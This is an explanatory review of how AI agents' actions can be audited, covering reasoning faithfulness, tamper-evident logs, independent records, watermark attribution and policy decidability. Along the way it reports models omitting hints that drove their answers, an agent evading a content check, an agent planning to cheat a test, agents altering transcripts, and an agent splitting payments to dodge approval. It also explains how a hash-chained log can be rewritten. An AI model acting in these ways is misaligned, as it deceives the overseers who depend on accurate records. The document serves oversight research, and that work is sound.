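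An explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. A model can also bypass the written reasoning, in which case the reasoning may be plausible but have had little effect on the answer.

Researchers test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, the prompt contained a hint such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation with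 spurious arithmetic that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

These results may be too pessimistic for agents. The two models in the first experiment date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. A model can also copy a hinted answer without reasoning, but it may be unable to complete a long task that way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, though it also cites evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier studies found reasoning models more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

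An auditor can learn more from what an agent's reasoning includes than from what it omits. If the email agent wrote that the check had rejected the street name and that it would describe the house instead, and the next draft did so, the auditor would have good grounds to think that the agent was evading the check. If the agent never mentioned the rejection in its reasoning, that would be only weak evidence that the rejection had no influence, because these experiments repeatedly show reasoning that leaves out a real cause. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose plan to cheat on a test was evident in its reasoning. They add that penalising such thoughts in training can teach a model to hide the behaviour, which would deprive auditors of their best evidence of this kind.

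### Whether companies can afford the record

Nian and colleagues take their main evidence on overhead from the blocking tool Aegis. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The software extracts the text from the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known risks, and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It records the call and the decision in every case, so the refused first email would stay in the log.

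Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. Users would hardly notice this delay, because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. These timings come from a local installation. Aegis's six false alarms in testing were all legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Aegis misses any call that bypasses its software, and it is more reliable at recording which component made a call than who started the task.

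Other developers also report small delays. Microsoft measured less than a millisecond per policy check in internal benchmarks of a similar control layer, and *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for adding an entry to a tamper-evident log.

Shaw's figures are worse, because that system waits for the database to write each decision to disk before answering. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation on a single laptop. An agent that takes a million actions a day averages about 12 a second, or 35 if it works only eight hours. Both rates are below the median, but the slowest of five repetitions reached only 19.4 a second, too slow for the eight-hour agent. Answering before the record is on disk removes the wait but brings back the risk of gaps. When Shaw crashed a database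 set up that way, it lost seven decisions over five runs, and the log's integrity check still passed every time.

A company must also decide what the software does when it cannot write the record. The software can refuse the action, which stops the agent's work, or let the action run and leave a marker that the decision is missing. By default, the product Shaw tested lets the action run and leaves the marker.

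It is much less clear whether existing agents keep adequate records. Nian and colleagues rely on a scan of six open-source projects that produced 617 security findings. Of these, 44% were critical, and 64% involved a tool accepting unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, and they call the result a lower bound.

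The inference is weak because code can have a security hole and still log every call. The findings came from the scanner presented in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which reads code without running it and so flags possible problems. On a benchmark with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. But *AgentLens* (2026) reports that the scanner identified no validated vulnerabilities in another project, Langflow. When Nian and colleagues scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw, an automatic review classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plugins. That share may not carry over to the six projects, but their count of findings still includes an unknown number of false alarms, so it can't be treated as a lower bound.

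Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built these tools themselves, that security findings are only a proxy for auditability, and that they have not fully audited any deployed system. They examined no commercial products. Shaw and Microsoft provide some outside support for the claim that recording adds an acceptable overhead, but there is no comparable support for the claim that today's agents fail to do it.

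### What the record costs in privacy

The more serious drawback of complete logging may be the risk to privacy. A log complete enough to reconstruct the email run contains the customers' files, the two drafts and the employee's instructions, so it duplicates the data whose disclosure led to the audit. The two database entries might lack arguments and results because an engineer reasonably decided not to copy customer data into a log.

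Nian and colleagues reply that companies should design the evidence better, through selective recording, redaction, encryption, or hashes (short fingerprints computed from data). Each option has drawbacks. A hash lets an auditor confirm that a file is the one the tool returned, but if the file has since changed, the auditor cannot recover the original text from the hash. Redaction removes private details, which are the facts in dispute in a disclosure case. Encryption preserves everything, but someone has to hold the key. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not shown which of these methods keeps enough detail for an audit.

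A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full contents encrypted for a few months, open them only after a complaint, and keep the less sensitive fields (times, tool names, versions, refusals, approvals) for much longer. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or makes purchases from users' accounts. If the complaint about the email came after the company had deleted the contents, the auditor could not establish what the database had returned, but could still find out that a check had refused the first draft and who had approved the second.

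## Whether the record can be trusted, and what to do when it is missing

An employee who expects blame for the disclosed email may be able to change the log before the auditor reads it. Evidence integrity is the protection that lets an auditor detect such changes. It is the σ in the five-part verdict. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it means |
|---|---|---|
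| 0 | None | People can change entries without anyone noticing |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Entries or batches carry digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the system that wrote the log |

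The blocking tool Aegis reaches level 3, so its short delay per call already includes the cost of signing.

The scale ranks techniques regardless of who controls them. If the recipient of the email suspects the company, an append-only log at an outside firm may be better evidence than a signed log whose key the company holds. Nian and colleagues note that signing a log protects it only against later changes. A company that signs its log on the day of the complaint cannot show that nobody changed it earlier.

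### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, a changed text gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a value. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) hashes each entry's content together with the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, adds a sequence number.

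Suppose the log of the email run contains these three entries, where H is the hash function:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tries to send the first draft | h₁ = H("GENESIS", 1, entry 1) |
| 2 | The check refuses the draft because it contains a customer's address | h₂ = H(h₁, 2, entry 2) |
| 3 | A manager approves the second draft | h₃ = H(h₂, 3, entry 3) |

An employee changes the reason in entry 2 to "attachment too large", which would make the agent's revision look innocent. What the auditor notices depends on how much else the employee changes:

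1. If the employee changes only the text, the auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets a value that differs from the stored h₂.
2. If the employee also replaces h₂ with the new value, entry 2 passes. Entry 3 now fails, because h₃ depends on the old h₂.
3. If the employee recomputes h₃ as well, all three entries pass and the auditor notices nothing.

The last step requires no secret because anyone can compute a hash, and a laptop could rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds. Removing the newest entries is even easier, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. Replaying the chain therefore can't confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log if the person under suspicion can write to the whole file. Ojewale and colleagues write that it can, which is too strong in that case.

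One remedy is a digital signature. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the private key can rebuild the hashes but cannot sign the new entries. The company can still sign them, and so can anyone who steals the key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across companies, promises that an agent cannot later deny a logged action, but only if nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key.

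The other remedy is to keep a copy outside the company's control. Because h₃ depends on every entry before it, the company needs to lodge only that value with a timestamping service or a public log. If the entries no longer produce h₃, somebody has changed them. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only such a copy can expose a person with full access who rewrites the entire table. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that with an append-only log on the company's own systems, the auditor still has to trust the operator. The company also has to lodge the hash soon after the entries are made. If it does so every midnight, the employee has until midnight to rewrite the day's entries.

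A company can use a hash chain and still delete customers' data after a few months. *aiAuthZ* computes each row's hash from the decision and a digest (itself a hash) of the contents, not from the contents directly, so the chain still verifies after the company erases the encrypted contents. The erasure becomes a new entry in the log.

Signatures may also weaken with age. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signatures on agents' logs are affected. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. A company that may need its logs in a lawsuit years from now should probably re-sign them under those standards soon, because once someone can forge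 the old signatures, a new signature can no longer show that the logs were unaltered before it was added.

### What a valid log can still get wrong

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed and hash-chained log contains three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the agent's account.

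Zhao and colleagues also prove that stronger protection of the same log would not help. In one possible history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In another, it also sends c without approval, and its software leaves c out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so its hashes, signatures and any outside copy are valid in both. No method that reads only this log can distinguish the two histories, so none can establish that every email had approval.

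The proof assumes that the agent, or the team that runs it, can omit an event. Some agents have altered their own transcripts, but events can also go missing without bad intent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its log). When the model puts several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one. The refused draft in the email case could disappear in the same way.

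False entries also pass verification. Dai and colleagues gave another harness, aider, a hash chain and made it falsify its own log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 more it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because it protects whatever the software writes. Even an accurate log can contain false information, for example when a database returns the wrong customer's file.

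Careful reading does not reliably expose these problems. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each log was genuine:

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

The researchers refined the changes until they were hard to spot, so readers might detect a careless forger's changes more often. Still, an auditor who found nothing odd in the log of the email run would have learned little about whether the log was genuine.

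### Who keeps the record

Dai and colleagues argue that an auditor needs a second record that the harness does not write. Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they placed a separate logging process at both points. It recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. A script then compared this record with the harness's own log. Anything missing from the harness's log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in that log was an invention or a rewrite.

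This method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules in advance. In an earlier test on 115 logs, it caught 109 alterations but also flagged 37 unaltered logs under the exceptions fixed beforehand. The researchers reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after they had read the logs. All the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that handles customers' email all day.

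A second record of the model's messages would not be enough if the harness also gave the model false information. In 11 runs, the researchers' software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The false result appeared in both records of the conversation. Only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, showed that the test had failed.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to assess each framework from its source code, and a second model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

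Whether a second record is independent depends on whom the auditor suspects. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second record-keeper for every kind of consequential action, such as the mail gateway for emails. If the company's IT department runs the gateway, its log is independent of the agent and the team in charge of it. That log may satisfy a manager who suspects the agent, but not an email recipient who suspects the company, because the company controls the gateway.

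The main candidates for keeping a record of the email run differ in what they can observe:

| Keeper | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Almost the whole run, including refusals and approvals | Anything its software drops | The deployer, or an employee with enough access |
| The mail service | The email it received and delivered | The refused draft, the approval and the database results | The mail service |
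| A third party that stores hashes | That the log existed in a certain form at a certain time | Whether the log was true or complete | The third party, though it could not invent a plausible log from hashes alone |

The mail service's records would be good evidence that the email was sent, but they would not include the first draft, because the check stopped it before the service received it. The best outside evidence of the refusal may be the model provider's records, since the model wrote the refused draft and the application would normally have sent the refusal back to it as a tool result. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the second record exactly. An auditor would have to request such copies before the provider deleted them.

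Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The receipt would include the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. Neither the agent nor the operator of its infrastructure could forge a receipt.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The design protects owners from operators, but in the email case the company is probably both. The recipient could not read the receipts without the company's help.

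The law does not yet determine who should keep the second record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for the other. Zhao and colleagues note that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A company could apparently meet the logging requirement with a log that only its own agent software writes.

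### Joining the logs of several companies

The email run may leave partial logs with the deployer, the model's provider, the outside service the agent queried and the mail service. The first difficulty is matching the entries. If the outside service logged only that the company's account made a request at 10:15, and the company's agents made forty requests in that minute, nobody can tell which one belonged to the email. A shared identifier sent with each request would solve this. Hashes could also help. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has the receiving organisation log the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. If the sender's log contains the same hash, the two entries very probably refer to the same request or to identical ones.

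Companies may also refuse to share their logs, which can contain trade secrets and other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that they exchange signed pointers. The outside service would publish the location and number of its log entry, a hash of the relevant data and a few harmless fields. If a court later ordered the service to produce the data, the auditor could use the hash to check that they matched the pointer. Until then, the auditor would know that an entry existed but not what it contained. A pointer is of little use if the service has deleted the data. Alternatively, a neutral party could run a ledger that collects entries from all the companies.

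These proposals are part of a broader design for audit trails, which Ojewale and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use, which instructions it had, and who approved its release. This information is often scattered across configuration files, tickets and emails. The proposed trail records technical events, such as the end of a training run or a change of settings, in the same chain as human decisions, such as approvals and exceptions. Every entry uses the same basic fields, so an investigator can select all the entries about one model or deployment.

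A trail like this could show that a new model version went live the day before the email, but it would be less help with the run itself. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail covers a model's life cycle, from training to monitoring, and has no entry types for an agent's retries, fallbacks or handoffs to other agents.

Somebody also has to make the companies' logs fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this task to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That works if there is one operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.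 In the first, the organisation can impose a log format, and in the second, the common rules could require an identifier and a minimum storage period, but in the third, nobody can set requirements.

Logs can conflict even when their entries are matched perfectly. For example, the company's log might show a request for one line of a customer's file while the service's log shows a request for the whole file. Both signatures can still be valid, because a signature ties a company to its own version without showing which version is true. Nian and colleagues say it is an open problem how companies with partial logs could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

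### When only the text survives

Sometimes the log is missing, or the text has passed through so many systems that nobody can connect it to a run. The auditor should first look for copies elsewhere, such as on the mail server or with the model's provider. Nian and colleagues note that no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace in what survives. But the text can carry a trace if the agents put one there as they wrote.

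Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, call their version of this implicit execution tracing. It is a kind of watermark for text that several agents wrote together, and it works as follows:

1. Each agent has its own secret key, and a trusted auditor holds a registry of the keys.
2. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a score. The agent's key and the last few tokens determine a slight adjustment to these scores, so that some tokens become a little more likely.
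3. Over a long enough passage, the agent chooses the favoured tokens more often than chance would predict.
4. The auditor tests the finished text against every key. The agent whose key fits a passage best is its likely author, and a change in the best-fitting key marks the point where another agent took over.

For the fourth step, the auditor averages the fit over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)]

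Here x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the key of agent a, and t is where the window starts. The method needs a window because a single token provides almost no evidence about its author. An email of two or three sentences may be too short to identify the author confidently.

The researchers tested groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The new watermarking method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1, using the text alone, assigned less than 33% correctly. Much of this advantage comes from having a watermark at all. When the researchers gave each agent its own key under two older watermarking schemes, the better one was only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points behind the new method. The new method did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics.

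Nian and colleagues report in *Auditable Agents* that, when all agents' names were removed, the watermarking method achieved "agent-level attribution" of 21.5% to 24.5%, against 0% to 4.2% for the baselines. These figures measure how often existing diagnostic methods could name the agent responsible for a failure, working from the transcript that the watermark had helped to reconstruct, not how often the watermarking method identified the author of a passage. With the names intact, the same diagnostic methods were right 33% to 54% of the time. The near-zero baselines are unsurprising, because without names or a watermark the diagnostic methods had almost no way to name anyone. With the watermark they were still wrong more than three times in four, which is far too often to blame a particular agent, let alone the company behind it.

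Even if the method made no mistakes, knowing which agent wrote a passage would not establish whether the system complied with policy. In the email case, the method might show that the drafting agent, not the research agent, wrote the sentence with the customer's address. It could not show whether a check had refused an earlier draft, whether the manager had approved the final one, or whether the address came from the database or the employee's instructions. Nian and colleagues therefore do not count the method as evidence for policy verdicts or as a way to repair a log that someone has altered.

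The method also requires cooperation in advance, because every agent must add the signal as it writes. Adding it requires control over the model's token scores, so for an agent built on a closed model, the model's provider would probably have to add it. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not study deliberate removal or forgery. The method therefore seems best suited to companies that trust each other enough to install it but do not want to share their logs.

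Even if no records survive, the auditor can still report that the log is missing. Zhao and colleagues treat a lost log as a finding about the company's record-keeping, separate from any finding about the agent, because an approval missing from the surviving records may still have been given.

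## Deciding whether an action complied with policy

Several policies applied to the email in the running example. The email could comply with some and violate others, so the auditor has to reach a separate verdict for each policy.

### Whose rules apply

Rules for one run can come from at least five sources:

| Source | Example in the email run | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Limits on disclosing customers' personal data | Whoever the law names, sometimes the customer |
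| The model provider's usage rules | No use of the model to deceive people | The provider |
| The deployer's instructions | A manager must approve every outgoing email | The company |
| The user's limits | Write to this recipient only | The employee, within the company's rules |
| An outside site's terms | No automated requests to the outside service | The service |

A party can waive only its own rules. The employee can tell the agent to write to a second recipient but cannot waive the need for the manager's approval. Neither the employee nor the company can waive the outside service's ban on automated requests.

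Many rules that seem to conflict differ only in strictness. If the employee permits an email and the company forbids it, the agent can respect both by not sending it, because a permission does not oblige it to act. Rules truly conflict when they impose duties that cannot both be met, such as a company's instruction to delete customer data after 30 days and a court's order to keep it. Someone then has to decide which rule takes priority. The court's order outranks the company's instruction, but the terms of two private companies may have no agreed ranking.

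A developer may train a model to put the deployer's instructions above the user's. Knowing this helps predict which instruction the agent will follow when the two conflict, but the agent has still not followed the other one. The auditor should report both the departure and the reason for it.

Sometimes no rule covers an action. If the company never said whether the agent may attach files, attaching one neither complies with its instructions nor violates them. Some companies forbid whatever they have not allowed, and others allow whatever they have not forbidden. That default is itself a policy, and the company needs to choose it before the run. Otherwise, if someone later complains, each side will pick the default that suits it.

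### When the user permits and the site forbids

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent in its Comet browser that shops on Amazon at customers' request, using their own accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud, saying Comet broke Amazon's terms of service by not disclosing when it was shopping for a real person.

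In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as a close question. The order never took effect, because the appeals court suspended it and then threw it out on 4 August.

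The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, a term in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), explains that the agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the agent's help. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California law was likely to fail for the same reason.

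The ruling assessed Amazon's chances of winning and was not a final judgment. Cooley notes that the result could differ for a company that controlled its agent more closely or whose servers communicated directly with the site. The court also left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). It declined to change its ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

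On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. No court had yet ruled on the contract claims. The same week, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and showed its users a notice that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

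A customer who agreed to Amazon's terms may also have broken them by buying through an agent. The same purchase can then be within the customer's limits, involve no violation of the anti-hacking law by Perplexity, and still breach Amazon's terms. An auditor therefore has to say whose duty each verdict concerns. The customer's permission does not rebut Amazon's complaint, though whether Amazon can enforce its terms is a separate legal question.

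Both sides have a case. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Comet acts inside the customer's own account, and the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon also complained that the agent might not find the customer the best price, but a customer could reasonably choose to take that risk.

### Structural and semantic policies

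To apply the appeals court's reasoning, an auditor would need to know which computers exchanged data, which a log of prompts and tool calls might not show. Nian and colleagues address this kind of gap in logs, but only for structural policies, which a machine can check from recorded fields. One of their examples is "This tool requires the user's prior approval". A semantic policy, such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", requires judgement about meaning.

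Checking an action against a structural policy has three possible outcomes: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the verdict is undecidable from the record. Nian and colleagues write the third as ⊥. Undecidable is stronger than unknown, which may only mean that nobody has checked the record yet. Rereading the same record will not settle an undecidable verdict.

The line between structural and semantic policies is not sharp. A machine can check for prior approval only after someone has defined approval, including whether a thumbs-up in a chat counts and whether approval of a draft still applies if the agent later shortens it. Similarly, Judge Chesney and the appeals court disagreed about who had done the "access," even though that looks like something a server log could establish.

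### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The main formal result in *Auditable Agents* is a condition under which a log cannot yield a verdict. It uses three sets:

- F_π is the set of fields that policy π requires, such as the approver's name.
- S_π is the set of steps in the run whose records could help decide the policy. For an approval rule, it includes the approval as well as the email.
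- F̂(s) is the set of fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log.

The proposition applies when S_π contains at least one step. If some field in F_π is missing from F̂(s) for every step s in S_π, then the policy is undecidable from the log. The proof is short:

1. To decide the policy, the log must supply every required field somewhere among the relevant steps. In symbols, F_π must be contained in the union of the sets F̂(s).
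2. The missing field is in none of those sets, so it is not in their union.
3. The log therefore fails the requirement in step 1 and supports neither "comply" nor "violate".

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows mostly from the definition in step 1. In practice, it means that a log's format can make a rule impossible to check, however many entries the log contains.

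The log from the earlier example held nine of the run's ten actions. It lacked the refused first attempt, and its two database entries lacked their arguments and results. Suppose the company had these four rules:

| Rule | Fields it requires | What the log holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager must approve each email before the agent sends it | Approver, version approved, times of approval and sending | All of them, in the right order | Comply |
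| Each outgoing email must copy the records mailbox | Recipients | All recipients, without that mailbox | Violate |
| The agent may read only the customer files listed in its task | The list, and the customer number in each query | The list, but no customer numbers | Undecidable |
| After a refusal, the manager must see the reason before approving a new version | The reason, and what the manager saw | Neither | Undecidable |

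Nian and colleagues call the share of policies that an auditor can decide the structural policy decidability rate:

decidability rate = 2 / 4 = 0.50

The company could raise this rate to 0.90 by adding sixteen trivial rules that can be decided from its log. A company with no rules scores 1 by convention, because none of its rules is undecidable. So the rate is useful only if the company did not choose the rules with the score in mind.

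To tell whether the agent followed the rule about customer files, the company needs to log only the customer number in each query. Copying the files themselves would pose a much greater risk to privacy.

The rule about refusals is easier to get wrong. An auditor who sees no refusal in the log may decide that the rule never applied and report compliance. That is justified only if the software would have logged any refusal that occurred. It is safer to check which fields the software can record before reading the log.

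The proposition can be too strict when a rule has several parts. Suppose payments must be under $500 and have a manager's approval. A payment of $900 violates the rule even if the log never records approvals, but under the proposition, approval is a required field, so the result is "undecidable". The company can avoid this by writing the two requirements as separate rules.

Meeting the condition in step 1 also does not guarantee a verdict, because the condition pools fields from different steps. A log that records the time of approval but not the time of sending meets the requirement for a time, but a reviewer cannot tell from it which came first. Listing the two times as separate required fields would fix this. The proposition can therefore expose some gaps in a log, but a log that passes may still be inadequate.

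### Evidence from outside the log

Nian and colleagues define accountability by what an auditor can determine from the log alone, but real auditors can also consult other records. The database probably keeps its own log of queries, and if that log contains customer numbers, the auditor can use it to check whether the agent read a file that was not on its list. The proposition still holds if "the log" means both logs together. But an auditor who reports "undecidable" should always list the records they had, since the verdict may only mean that they need to ask the database team for its log.

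An auditor can sometimes infer a fact from the software's design that no log contains. For example, the agent's log might have no field for approvals, but the mail tool might refuse to send any message that hasn't been approved. If the auditor can confirm that this version of the tool was running and that the email could not have left by another route, the sent email is evidence of an approval. The formal model does not allow for this inference because it uses only the fields preserved in log entries.

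The same approach might show whether the rule about refusals was followed. The model provider's copy of the conversation could show that a check refused the first draft. If the approval page in use that day had no space for earlier refusals, the manager cannot have seen the reason there, which would be strong evidence of a violation. Otherwise the auditor may have to ask the manager whether they saw it, and the manager has an obvious interest in the answer.

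Outside evidence takes time to get. Nian and colleagues define audit detection latency as the time between a violation and the earliest moment it could be detected from the record. For the missing copy to the records mailbox, this latency is almost zero even if nobody reads the log for a year, because the log lists the recipients as soon as the agent sends the email. A company that wants to know how quickly it catches violations needs to measure the time until someone finds them.

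If no other evidence turns up, it would be fairer for the company to report the rule as undecidable and check separately whether it had kept the fields it was supposed to keep. Counting the rule as followed would reward poor logging, while counting it as violated could blame an employee for a field that the software never recorded.

### Rules that take judgement

Whether a job title and a small town could identify a customer depends on how many people in the town have that job and what the recipient already knew. Even a perfect log of the run would contain neither fact. Nian and colleagues leave open which semantic policies a machine could check from a log, and how much more the log would have to record.

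A company can replace a semantic rule with a structural one that a machine can check, such as a ban on names, street addresses and account numbers. The two rules can give different results. The ban allows "the only vet in town", which can identify a person, but forbids an email confirming a customer's own address to her. Compliance with the structural rule is some evidence of compliance with the semantic one, but an auditor should report only which rule was checked.

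Otherwise, a person or a language model has to judge. Language models already do this in several safety benchmarks, including R-Judge and Agent-SafetyBench. Nian and colleagues say these benchmarks only partially support checking policies.

People also make mistakes when judging compliance. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy. A prepared test with a written policy should be easier to judge than an unfamiliar incident.

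Dai and colleagues asked three language models to spot altered logs, and the results differed widely between models, which is a reason for caution about using language models to judge compliance. The models were looking for forgery rather than policy violations, so their error rates do not carry over. But if models differ as much when they judge compliance, the verdict on an email could depend on which model the company used.

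A high rate of agreement between judges can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts and each flags four, but only one transcript is on both lists. They agree about 94 of the 100, mostly because both passed the same harmless runs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.22

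Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance (0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers agreed on only one of the seven transcripts that either of them flagged.

A company that tests a model as a judge should therefore measure missed violations and false alarms separately for each rule. It will need known violations to test with, because a random sample may not contain any. If one action in 10,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of containing no violations. The company could use confirmed complaints or write its own examples, though a judge might find invented violations easier to spot. Even a judge that caught all 100 known violations in a test could be missing as many as 3% of violations, at 95% confidence.

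For a single disputed email, two people could independently apply the rule and name any passage they think breaks it. If they disagree, the auditor should report the disagreement. This differs from being unable to decide whether a structural rule was followed, because better records might not help. The company can make the rule clearer, but only for future runs.

### Keeping to the letter of a rule

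Suppose a manager must approve any payment over $1,000. The payment system blocks the agent's payment of $1,200 to a supplier, and the agent then makes three payments of $400 to the same supplier. Each payment complies with the rule, although the supplier has received the full $1,200 without approval.

A company that judges an agent's actions only by a policy's wording would have to foresee every variation the agent might try. An agent can try many in a few seconds, and each refusal gives it information about what will get through. There is still good reason to stick to the wording, because people who build or use an agent need to know in advance what they may do, and after an incident everyone can describe a rule's purpose in the way that suits them.

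The company could write a better structural rule that adds up all payments to one supplier within a week. It could also have a general rule against getting around a refusal, but that rule is semantic, and applying it takes evidence of why the agent split the payment. If the supplier had asked for three instalments, the agent did nothing wrong. If the supplier had not asked and the agent split the payment two seconds after the refusal, the agent was more likely evading the refusal.

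The auditor can report that the payments complied with the approval rule. If the company also had a rule against evasion, the auditor can report that the payments violated it. Otherwise, the auditor can point out the loophole but should not report a violation.

The Amazon case has a version of this problem. Cooley warns developers that agents run a greater legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. A developer could therefore route traffic through customers' computers purely to stay outside the anti-hacking law. It is far from clear that this would defeat the law's purpose, although Amazon might call it evasion. The appeals court read the law as being about who enters a computer, and Amazon's security concerns did not persuade the court.

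### Steps that comply and an outcome that does not

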